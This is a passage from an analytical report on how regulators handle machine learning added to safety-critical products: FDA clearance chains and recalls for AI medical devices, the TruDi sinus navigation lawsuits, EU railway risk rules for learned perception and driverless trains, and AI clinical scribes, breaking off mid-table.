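*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the clearance summaries of 119 software-heavy devices with the makers' advertising. The makers of 15 devices advertised AI or something close to it, but the summaries didn't mention AI and the devices weren't on the FDA's list of AI devices. For example, the maker of NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, advertised "cutting-edge AI", while the summary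 mentioned only an algorithm. Advertising for another eight devices used vaguer words like "smart".

This could mean that the FDA is clearing devices without noticing their learned components, or that companies are marketing ordinary software as AI. The study can't show which, and its criteria were broad enough to count phrases such as "predictive analytics". An older database, *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, shows a similar gap. Of 64 devices that some source had described as AI, the FDA's announcements described only 29 that way.

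The list has other gaps. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that many Class I devices and some Class II devices are exempt from review before sale, so they may have no summary to search. A maker can also add a learned component after clearance, as happened with the TruDi surgical navigation system. If the maker decides that such a change needs no new submission, the FDA publishes nothing new.

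These gaps also affect the research on predicates. The study of 2024 devices treated a predicate as free of AI if it wasn't on the list. Some of those 50 predicates may have contained a learned component that nobody mentioned, so the true share of chains that start without AI could be lower than a third.

### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of them, or 6.3 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. One of the researchers, Tinglong Dai, told MedTech Dive that the early recalls have "something to do with the 510(k) clearance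 pathway".

That may be true, but a later study suggests another explanation for at least part of the pattern. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Windecker's 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Of the devices that combine software with hardware, such as scanners, 12.1 per cent had been recalled, compared with 2.1 per cent of those that consist only of software. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable or an overheating part, and its maker may see no need for a clinical study of the whole machine. Hardware could therefore account for both the missing studies and the recalls.

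Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues included hardware and estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study, and a 3.7 per cent chance if it had one. The ranges around both figures are wide and overlap almost completely, so the link between missing studies and recalls is plausible but far from established.

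The recall records also don't show clearly how often the learned component was at fault. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. Such errors could come from a badly trained network or from a bug that puts the wrong patient's name on a scan. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most common problem was with how people used them.

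A low number of recalls is also weaker evidence for software than for hardware. A maker can correct a program with a routine update, and Lee and colleagues didn't count updates that the maker hadn't labelled as recalls. A learned component can slowly get worse as hospitals buy new scanners or their patients change. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, notes that nobody has to report this kind of decline to the FDA.

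### The case for the route

In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro calls the 510(k) route the right approach for most medical devices, and it has several advantages. When dozens of companies sell software that finds the same kind of bleed, a full review of each product would mostly repeat the same work. Comparing each product with an older one lets the FDA concentrate on what is new and gives patients access to improved versions months earlier.

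The FDA also keeps considerable power under this procedure. It can reject a predicate or ask for clinical data, and in 2023 it drafted guidance on when a 510(k) needs such data. The special controls for a category, including any the FDA set in a De Novo decision, apply to every later device in that category. However, the law tells the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs to judge equivalence, so a reviewer who wants a trial has to explain why the comparison can't work without one.

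Finally, most of these devices are advisory. Clark and colleagues note that AI devices generally count as minor or moderate risks on the assumption that a physician reviews their suggestions. But physicians, like drivers with automatic braking, may check less carefully once they trust the system. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports on a commentary in which Nigam Shah of Stanford and his colleagues argue that reviewers should examine the model together with the care it leads to. They add that the FDA has limited means to do so.

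### Whether the FDA decided about learning or about likeness

The FDA knowingly considered whether a learned program should screen patients without a doctor when it reviewed IDx-DR, so that review was a full decision point. The same is largely true of the other De Novo devices at the start of the chains.

When a new device does the same job as an older AI device (its predicate), the FDA relies on its earlier decision about the predicate. This is sensible for a second program that finds wrist fractures, but much less so when a chain of predicates has moved from fractures to breast cancer, because whether a learned component can be trusted depends on the task and the data, which have both changed.

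The hardest cases are the AI devices whose predicates had no AI, roughly a third of the total. To clear them, the FDA had to conclude that the new technology raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the submission described the learned component, this was a real but narrow decision about machine learning. The FDA decided that the old questions were good enough, but not whether a trained program should do the job at all. If the submission mentioned only an algorithm, as the NovaGuide summary did, the reviewers may not have known that they were making a decision about machine learning.

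The FDA has judged whether AI devices resemble older ones far more often than it has judged the machine learning itself. Dai has suggested that the agency could revoke a clearance after five years if the device has no public clinical data or other proof that it works in practice. To keep its clearance, a maker would then need evidence from its own device, whichever predicate it had cited.

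## The TruDi surgical navigation system: machine learning added to a device on sale

Injury reports rarely show whether a learned component was at fault. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons find their way around the sinuses. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale, and two patients who later had strokes are suing.

### Before machine learning

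The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, and a surgeon working through the nostrils can't see far ahead. TruDi shows the tip of the instrument on a scan of the patient's head, much as a satnav shows a car on a map. This doesn't require machine learning. A pad generates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software uses that current to calculate where the tip is, and a tracker on the forehead corrects for head movements.

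Johnson & Johnson (2018), which then owned the seller, Acclarent, announced that surgeons had completed the first cases on 16 April 2018. The FDA had cleared the system a month earlier through the 510(k) route, as Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* (2018) shows. Innolitics, a device consultancy, republishes the FDA's clearance documents, and its pages for version 2 and version 3 complete the chain:

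| Cleared | System | Predicate | Error in simulated surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Acclarent ENT Navigation System | CARTO ENT | 0.63 mm |
| January 2020 | TruDi version 2 | The 2018 system and one by Fiagon | 1.1 mm |
| July 2023 | TruDi version 3 | TruDi version 2 | 1.2 mm |

The error nearly doubled over the three clearances, much like the linen cart's stopping distance. But it stayed well under the specified limit of 2 millimetres, and version 2 was more accurate than the Fiagon system, whose error was 1.79 millimetres. Version 2 also covered more of the head, so the tests may not be fully comparable.

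### What the learned functions do

On 30 September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced a software package with two new functions. TruSeg marks structures such as the eyes and the brain on a CT scan taken before the operation, and TruDi warns the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that doesn't cross bone. Acclarent said the package as a whole used a machine learning algorithm, but a conventional algorithm can find a shortest route, so machine learning is probably used mainly to recognise the anatomy.

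Both functions are advisory. According to Acclarent, the magnetic tracking still calculates where the instrument is, not the learned component. But that component could contribute to an injury. If TruSeg marked an artery three millimetres from its real position, a warning could come too late. If it missed the artery, there would be no warning, and a surgeon who relied on warnings might carry on.

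Acclarent later extended the warnings to a cutting tool. *J&J MedTech launches new sinus procedure tool at Mount Sinai*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a shaver blade that works with the AI navigation to alert surgeons when they are working near the brain or eyes.

### What the clearance documents show

It is unclear whether the FDA examined the learned functions before surgeons began to use them. The FDA's *TPLC*, an overview of this type of device, lists two clearances for Acclarent, which appear to be those for the shaver blade and version 3. The FDA may have cleared the 2021 package under another product code, or Acclarent may have decided that the package needed no new submission. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives some support to the second explanation. It lists software version 2.3.1 under the clearance from January 2020, so Acclarent seems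 to have released at least some later software without a new clearance.

For version 3, Acclarent used a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a maker's own device. The FDA cleared it in 28 days, according to 510k Database's *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2026). In the public summary, Acclarent said the intended use and main feature were the same as version 2's. It listed "segmentation manual editing" and a 3D view of the path to the target among the software enhancements. Segmentation means marking the anatomy, so surgeons could now correct markings like those TruSeg produces. But Acclarent didn't mention machine learning there or explain where the markings come from.

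The learned functions therefore seem to have become part of the baseline without a public comparison of their own. A comparison of version 3 with version 2 covers the new editing tool, but not necessarily the program whose output the surgeon edits. The full submission may well contain more than the summary.

The tests for version 3 compared the instrument's displayed position with measurements from a very accurate robot. Acclarent also checked the software's functions and electrical safety, and rehearsed the whole procedure from loading the scan to navigating. It submitted no clinical data. The published accuracy figures cover only the instrument's position, not how often the software marks the anatomy correctly.

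### The Reuters investigation

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) brought the case to public attention. Before the 2021 change, the FDA had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull, and in another, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose.

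Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. That points at least as much to the magnetic tracking as to the learned functions, and several recalls show how the tracking can go wrong:

- On 12 November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible consequences.
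- In September 2023, Acclarent recalled 141 systems because version 2.3.1 showed the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong place. The FDA put this down to a change in the software's design, without mentioning machine learning.
- In July 2024 there was another recall of miscalibrated suction instruments, 265 of them, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024).
- In October 2025, certain combinations of adapter and patient tracker turned out to be potentially too inaccurate. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) puts the number of units at 1,198.

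In late November 2026, the FDA's overview still listed no newer TruDi recall.

### The two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had hers in May 2023. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, used TruDi in both operations. Each woman alleges that a carotid artery was injured, causing a stroke, and that the system's AI was partly to blame.

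Fernihough's suit goes further, alleging that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters doesn't explain what the 80 per cent measured. If it was the share of scans that the software marks correctly, one scan in five would be marked wrongly. It could also be the overlap between the software's outline of a structure and an expert's, in which case 80 per cent might be tolerable for a large structure but poor for a narrow artery.

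Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance summary lists Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations or establish whether the surgeon gave the warning, because a court order keeps much of the evidence confidential.

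Before suing, Ralph had tried to find out whether her injury came from an error by the surgeon, an error by the company monitoring her nerves, or a defect in the navigation system. A trial court ordered Acclarent to answer questions under oath and hand over documents. An appeal court reversed the order on 7 June 2024 in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). Ralph had not shown why she needed the evidence before filing a suit, and her lawyer had already pointed to a recall and complaints from surgeons. Acclarent had also offered to disclose, in a sworn statement, who supplied the AI and whether the FDA had approved its inclusion, but Ralph's lawyer insisted on questioning the company.

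Yeary (2024), writing on a blog about drug and device law, welcomed the ruling, arguing that patients should have to commit to a lawsuit before they can see a company's internal records. This protects companies from speculative searches for evidence. But for a learned component, the company holds nearly all the useful evidence, so a patient may have to sue to find out whether there are grounds to sue.

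Ralph did sue. In January 2025 her lawyers asked the court to make the surgeon hand over evidence, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Both cases were still open when Reuters published its investigation.

### Four ways to get from 8 reports to 100

Reuters counted eight reports from the first three and a half years and at least 100 from roughly the next four. The monthly rate rose about tenfold, which is far too much to be chance. This doesn't show that TruDi became more dangerous, because the number of reports also depends on how many operations surgeons perform with the system and how often somebody reports a problem.

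The numbers of reports below match Reuters' counts, but all the other figures are invented.

| Scenario | Operations | Problems per 100 operations | Share reported | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8,000 | 1 | 10% | 8 | 1 |
| After: sales grew | 100,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 1 |
| After: people report more | 20,000 | 1 | 50% | 100 | 5 |
| After: the device got worse | 20,000 | 5 | 10% | 100 | 5 |
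| After: the device improved | 100,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 100 | 1 |

Knowing the number of operations would help a lot. If surgeons had used TruDi 100,000 times since the change, reports per operation would be no higher than before. If they had used it 20,000 times, reports per operation would have risen fivefold, but this could be because the device got worse or because people became more willing to report problems. The same uncertainty applies at 100,000 operations, since the rate would stay the same if the device had become twice as safe and people had become twice as likely to report problems.

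Reporting habits may well have changed. The first of the recalls came six weeks after the AI launch, and the notice for the 2023 recall asked customers to report any problems to the company. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Even if the device did get worse, the cause might be an ordinary bug in the same update rather than the learned component. The counts give the FDA good reason to ask Integra for better data, but they are weak evidence that the AI injured anyone.

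### The records that would settle it

Three kinds of data would go a long way towards an answer.

1. **Operations by software version.** If hospitals installed the 2021 package at different times, analysts could compare those that had it with those that didn't in the same month. Sales growth would then matter much less, and so would any change in reporting habits that affected all hospitals equally.
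2. **Logs of the learned functions.** These would show whether TruSeg was on, what it marked, whether the surgeon corrected it and whether a warning sounded.
3. **Error against a reference.** Engineers would measure the displayed position of the instrument against a robot, as in the clearance tests, and separately compare the software's markings with experts' outlines on the same scans.

In Ralph's case, a log showing that TruSeg and TruPath were off would nearly rule out the learned functions as a cause. If TruSeg was on, engineers could run the same version on her scan and check whether it marked the carotid artery in the right place.

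It is uncertain whether such a log exists. In the summary for version 3, Acclarent listed archiving patient data as a function that version 2 did not support. Both operations took place before the FDA cleared version 3. The older software may have kept other logs, and the hospitals probably still have the scans, but the scans don't show what the software displayed during the operations.

It can even be unclear which software version is installed. According to an FDA recall notice, Stryker, which makes a competing navigation system, found in 2024 that some customers' systems were running software it had never released. This software displayed instruments in the wrong position.

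Reuters also describes at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic was able to investigate each report, and concluded that the device had missed only one event and that some of the other reports came from problems with displaying the data. Medtronic did the review itself and declined to explain every incident in full, but the review does separate the learned component's errors from other problems.

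If nobody records which version a surgeon used and what the machine-learning component did, a court has little basis for deciding whether that component caused an injury. The FDA would have the same difficulty if it later had to decide whether to restrict the component or let it do more.

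## European railways: a strict test for driving, an easier way in for inspection and advice

In the linen cart example, ten small changes each passed because the hospital compared every version only with the one before it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires European railway companies to add such changes up when they assess the risk of changing a train, a track or a way of working.

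### Who judges whether a change is significant

The company that wants to make the change judges it first. The regulation calls this company the proposer, and it can be a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance firm or a manufacturer. If the change has no effect on safety, the proposer can go ahead. Otherwise it decides "by expert judgement" whether the change is significant, unless the country has its own rule for this. Article 4 gives six criteria:

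- **Failure consequence:** how bad the credible worst case would be, allowing for safety barriers outside the changed system.
- **Novelty:** how new the change is, both to the railway sector and to the company.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to watch the change in service and step in.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system.
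- **Additionality:** how significant the change is when the proposer also counts recent safety-related changes that it had judged not significant.

Article 4 sets no scores or thresholds, so two careful companies could reach different answers about the same change.

The additionality criterion is meant to catch small changes that add up. According to the regulation's preamble, changes are counted from when the regulation took effect or when the company last carried out the full risk process on that part of the system, whichever is later. The FDA's baseline for software changes works in much the same way.

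There are two ways around it. Under the preamble, only changes to "the same part of the system" count, and the proposer has a good deal of freedom to decide where one part ends and another begins. A change with no effect on safety also doesn't count, even if it makes possible a later change that does affect safety.

### What happens after a finding of "not significant"

If the proposer finds that a change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the finding. It then uses its own safety methods, and no independent assessor has to look at the work. *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from webinars at Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), stresses that the company must still identify and control the risks.

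If a change is judged significant, an independent assessment body must examine the proposer's risk analysis and write a report. This body can belong to the proposer's own company if it meets the independence requirements. The proposer then accepts the change on the basis of the report. The national safety authority gets involved only where EU law requires it, for instance when a train needs a new authorisation.

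There seem to be no public figures on how often companies apply additionality, or how often it turns a small change into a significant one. This is partly because, under the rule, the findings stay in company files. Outsiders therefore can't tell a company that never adds up its changes from one that always does and finds the total small.

The six criteria remained in place after a 2015 amendment, which added common targets for failure rates. A larger review is now being prepared. The EU Agency for Railways set out its ideas in February 2025 in the *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025). Railway associations responded with a letter, published by EIM (2025), that supports the common safety methods in general. The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, reports that the Commission has since drafted a formal mandate for the review.

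Modified trains also face a separate test of whether the change could reduce the vehicle's overall safety level. UNIFE (2026), the association of railway suppliers, complains that companies and authorities interpret this phrase differently, and wants to return to the criteria of Regulation 402/2013. That would probably give more weight to the proposer's own judgement.

### Four steps for a camera in the cab

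Suppose a train operator fits a camera behind the windscreen. In the first year, it only records, so investigators have footage after an accident. In the second year, a program trained on those recordings recognises signals and chimes when one is red. In the third year, the program also recommends a speed. In the fourth year, it applies the brakes if the train approaches a red signal too fast.

The example is invented, and so are the findings below, but a company could reasonably defend each of them.

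| Step | Credible failure | Argument for a small change | Finding if judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The pictures are lost | Nobody drives by them | No effect on safety |
| Prompts about signals | No chime at a red signal | The driver still watches the signals | Not significant |
| Advises on speed | The advice is too fast | The driver still chooses the speed | Not significant |
| Brakes | Hard braking for no reason, or none at a red signal | A stopped train is usually safe, and the driver can still brake | Open to argument |

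Several criteria get easier to meet as the camera's role grows. By the third year the software is no longer new to the company, so its novelty score falls just as the software starts to matter more. Each step also looks reversible, because the company can switch the software off at any time.

A driver who has heard the chime at every red signal for two years may begin to wait for it, and switching off the software would not immediately bring back the habit of watching for signals without it. The failure consequence may therefore be worse than it looks when the driver is counted as a barrier outside the system.

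Additionality requires the company, in the fourth year, to compare a driver who reads every signal unaided with a trained program that reads the signals and can stop the train. The credible worst case is now that the program misses a red signal while the driver is waiting for the chime, and the train passes the signal at speed. I think the combined change is clearly significant, and a cautious company would already have said so in the third year.

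All this assumes the company treats the camera's functions as one system. If it files the chime under driver information, the speed advice under energy saving and the braking under brakes, each file contains only one small change. The first step doesn't count in either case, although it supplied the pictures used to train the program.

### Acting alone and informing a person

The French railway safety authority, EPSF, would see a clear difference between the third step and the fourth. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2023) separates learned components that act on safety from those that inform a person who decides. It counts a component as acting if nobody systematically checks its output first. A hand-written braking program that relies on a learned signal reader therefore falls into the stricter category. EPSF admits that it has no expertise in machine learning and offers the note as initial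 thoughts for debate.

If the component acts, the company has to show an upper limit on how often the component makes dangerous errors. EPSF cites the targets in Regulation 402/2013. A function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. For a critical accident, which typically affects far fewer people, the target is once in ten million hours. A company may use a looser target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall.

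Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such rates. To show the less strict rate with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take seven and a half years to run that many hours, and 750 years to run enough for the stricter rate.

The targets apply to the whole function, so other equipment can make up for some of the learned component's errors. Some errors don't matter. EPSF describes a train that brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up when it detects smoke, to avoid stopping beside a fire. The train still brakes if the program mistakes a person for an animal, but it accelerates towards the person if the program mistakes them for smoke.

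If the component only informs someone, EPSF wants the company to state the expected accuracy, but not guarantee it. The person needs training, some other way to check the output, and reminders that the system can be wrong. EPSF also points out that these safeguards are weaker when the system fails to give a warning, because the person then has no warning to question.

Suppose a line has 200 cracked rails. A program finds 190 of them and also marks 300 harmless scratches. An inspector checks all 490 places and rejects the 300 scratches. Her review removes every false alarm but doesn't find the ten missed cracks, because she only checks the places the program marked.

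The program may still be an improvement. If inspectors on foot used to find 160 of the 200 cracks, the railway now misses ten instead of 40. If some inspectors kept checking on foot, they might find a few of those ten.

### Changes outside the program

EPSF staff developed the argument in a 2024 conference paper by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. They find it hard to imagine a formal proof that a learned component is accurate, and expect the safety case to rely partly on statistics. They also stress that the French authority approves a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, not a learned component separately, so the application has to explain what the component does inside it.

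This could give the authority a proper decision point for a new train. Later changes are harder, because a learned component can become less accurate when something else changes. The paper's examples include a windscreen with a different tint and a new signal design. A workshop that fits darker windscreens would normally check that the glass is strong and that the driver can see through it, but it might not think to retest the signal reader.

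Boucault and colleagues leave open whether the railway's usual process for changes is enough to catch such cases, and whether the certification needs a periodic review. But they are clear that after an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did, which means recovering the version in use at the time and the data it received. Such records would make disputes like the one over the TruDi navigation system much easier to settle.

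### Inspection, planning and driver monitoring

Railways already use machine learning for many jobs other than driving. *Enhancing Railways with Industry 4.0*, a review by Vaiola, Boccellino and colleagues (2025), mentions programs that look for damaged rails and missing fasteners, estimate how long parts will last, and suggest when to repair them. Inspection trains can collect data at up to 200 km/h. Public accounts of these tools mostly describe what they can do, and rarely what a company had to show before using them.

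A planning system described in 2024 analyses incident reports and maintenance records to help a railway regulator decide what to inspect. Those decisions previously depended on human judgement and fixed schedules. If a European regulator introduced such a system for its own use, Regulation 402/2013 would not require an assessment, because the regulation does not list regulators as proposers. A maintenance company that used similar software to plan repairs would have to consider the six criteria, because the change could affect maintenance.

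In November 2016 a tram overturned on a sharp bend at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, and seven people died. The following year the operator fitted its trams with a device that watches the driver's face and eyes and raises an alarm at signs of tiredness or distraction. The device doesn't drive the tram. The operator didn't have to apply the six criteria, because the regulation exempts trams in countries that exclude them from EU railway safety law, as Britain had done.

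Tram makers have also adopted radar and cameras from car driver assistance to warn of collisions. Some of these systems brake if the driver doesn't respond, so trams have progressed from warnings to automatic braking, as cars did.

The easier treatment of inspection and advice is reasonable as long as the older safeguards stay in place. A program that looks for cracks does little harm by missing some if staff still inspect the track as often as before. But a manager may later cut the foot patrols because the program has worked well. Its misses would then be much more dangerous, even though the software hadn't changed.

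### Why a driverless train can't arrive the same way

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, in Kobe and Lille for example, without using machine learning to watch the track. Equipment along the line communicates with the trains, and barriers or platform doors can keep people off the track. Main-line trains run on open track, with level crossings and signals made for human eyes. Without a driver, the train needs another way to detect a person or a fallen tree, and engineers don't know how to do that well without machine learning.

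Removing the driver is also hard to overlook. The company has to show that the new system is safe. Under the regulation, it can do this by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain why the first two don't help much. EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. Existing driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in protected surroundings.

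Some engineers want to compare the system with a human driver, but researchers disagree about how good drivers are at this job. One simple assumption is that a driver makes one error per 1,000 hours. A 2024 study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Trains need a long distance to stop, so a driver can see an obstacle clearly and still hit it. If a new system only had to match that record, the target could be fairly low.

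That leaves explicit risk estimation. The government-funded German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with a learned component. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports the results. The project listed 22 ways in which machine learning could undermine safety, such as wrong labels in the training data or poor performance in fog. For each relevant concern, engineers set a checkable requirement and looked for evidence that the system met it. Experts had to choose many of the thresholds for these requirements, because it was often unclear how much a given weakness would affect the train's safety.

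The project found usable methods for most of the list, but could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

- Artificial training images may differ from real ones in ways that matter.
- The system may fail in rare situations.
- Engineers may not know how uncertain its answers are.
- Conditions may change after the train enters service.

The second gap seems the most serious to me, since people on the track are already rare for any one train. Zeller and Schnitzer deserve credit for publishing the list. The project team did not examine all four gaps equally. They left out uncertainty, for instance, and they knew of methods for detecting changed conditions but had not yet applied them to the train.

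The project's approach also allows a trial in shadow mode, where the system runs on an ordinary train but its output controls nothing. The cab camera's first year could have served the same purpose if the operator had said at the start what the recordings were for and what result would justify the next step.

According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn considered it acceptable for the system to fail 1 per cent of the times it is needed. How strict that is depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. To stay below one missed obstacle in ten million hours, a train with this system could meet only one obstacle in 100,000 hours, or one in 25 years at 4,000 hours a year. The permitted rate of misses could be higher if many misses would do no harm.

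### A calculation for slow freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) are more optimistic. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, they calculate that cameras alone could make obstacle detection safe enough for a driverless freight train. They set the limit at one dangerous miss in ten million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3. They consider the stricter SIL 4 unnecessary because a freight train carries few people.

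Their design has three redundant detection modules. Each has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so it misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or something else in the system fails.

The main calculation goes like this:

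1. Each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles.
2. If the two channels in a module make their mistakes independently, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016.
3. The train meets an obstacle, or a situation with degraded images, twice in 24 hours. One module would then miss something about once in 7,500 hours.
4. If the three modules are also independent, all of them fail with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
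5. At two occasions a day, that gives a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one miss in 2.9 billion hours.

The result is almost 300 times better than the limit, even though each component misses one obstacle in 25. Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the components miss obstacles independently of each other.

Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is so hard to see that all six channels miss it, perhaps a person in dark clothes at the mouth of a tunnel. The train would miss an obstacle about once in 120,000 hours, 83 times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, all six channels must miss the same obstacle less than about once in 830,000 obstacles. To demonstrate this directly with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent test images of obstacles, with no shared misses.

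Gleirscher and colleagues propose a less demanding test. For each image, they identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer, then check statistically whether the two channels' choices are related. This is a sensible way to find channels that work too much alike, but it can easily miss a relationship that appears in only a few images out of a million. The researchers also suggest adding radar or laser scanners, which would probably do more than extra cameras to prevent both channels from missing the same thing.

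The calculation has other limits. It covers speeds only up to 120 km/h, because the researchers found no reliable error rates for faster trains. It assumes that the cameras can detect when fog or snow blocks their view. It also counts only missed obstacles and leaves out unnecessary stops, which are likely to be common because any of the six channels can trigger the brakes.

The argument as it stands doesn't meet the railway standards either. They allow engineers to use redundancy against random hardware faults, but bad training causes a different kind of fault. The researchers therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, for this part of the train.

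*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report from the Bremen group (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), limits machine learning to perception. Conventional software decides how the train reacts, and engineers can certify it under the existing railway standards. The group considers driverless freight trains and metros certifiable with this division, but not driverless high-speed passenger trains. According to the report, by the end of 2023 no prototype for open track had full approval to run without staff on board.

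### Leaving the safety claim to a conventional checker

Some engineers would avoid the problem by not relying on the learned component for safety. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes the company's study for the International Union of Railways. A neural network processes images and gives a provisional result that the track is clear. A separate, conventionally written controller checks this result against rules about the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and how sharply they curve. Only the controller has to meet the safety standard, so nobody needs to explain how the network reached its result. CLEARSY has built a proof of concept.

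*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) makes the general case for this approach. Railway signalling already does something similar, turning signals red when the equipment detects certain faults. With a reliable safety layer underneath, an error by the learned component causes an unnecessary stop rather than an accident. Engineers could even let the component keep learning in service, which EPSF's demand for a frozen version would rule out. The company still has to extend the safety case to show that the new component can't interfere with the safety layer.

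Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge some of the approach's drawbacks. A checker that inspects the component's output will reject any answer outside its rules, even a better one. Frequent false alarms would also make a railway unreliable, though unreliability is much easier to tolerate than collisions.

Obstacle detection poses a more basic difficulty. If the network drew two rails straight through a fallen tree, their spacing and curvature could still be correct, and a checker that looked only at geometry would accept them. To catch the error, the checker would need its own information about the tree. One of the designs that Winther and Fredriksen describe hands control back to the older, proven system when the learned one runs into problems. On most main-line trains, that would mean handing obstacle detection back to the driver, who already does it.

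In the cab camera example, a conventional checker could easily reject any recommended speed above the limit for that stretch of line. It couldn't detect that the camera had missed a red signal unless it received the signal's colour another way, such as by radio. But a train that receives the colour by radio doesn't need a camera to read the signal.

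## AI note-takers in clinics: from transcripts to suggestions and orders

The cars, trains and scanners in the earlier cases already needed some form of certification when engineers added machine learning to them. AI note-takers for doctors, by contrast, relied on machine learning from early on but began as office software, outside medical-device law. They have since gained functions that can bring them under it.

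AI note-takers, often called AI scribes, record a consultation and turn it into text for the patient's record. Most use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

### How the functions grew

Nuance, which Microsoft later bought, launched an AI scribe in 2020 with human reviewers checking its drafts. A 2023 version, built on the language model GPT-4, sent its drafts straight to the doctor. Dragon Copilot, which Microsoft announced in March 2025, could also draft referral letters and pick out orders that the doctor had spoken aloud.

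Other makers went further. Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare* reported in 2025 that some scribes sold in Australia could suggest treatments, draft care plans, propose items to bill for and make follow-up phone calls. Most scribes did not yet suggest diagnoses or treatments.

Each of these steps is technically small. A language model that can summarise a patient's account of chest pain can also list possible causes, so the maker may need to add little more than a new instruction and a new button.

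### Where the legal status changes

The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, explains the limits with nine examples in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. Guidance from the TGA, the MHRA's Australian counterpart, contains eight nearly identical examples. The table shows whether a scribe counts as a medical device at each step.

| What the scribe does | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
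|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | No | No | No |
| Summarises it | Probably not | No | No |
| Proposes codes for conditions the doctor named | Probably not | No | No |
| Prepares an order the doctor stated, for approval | Probably not | No | Probably not |
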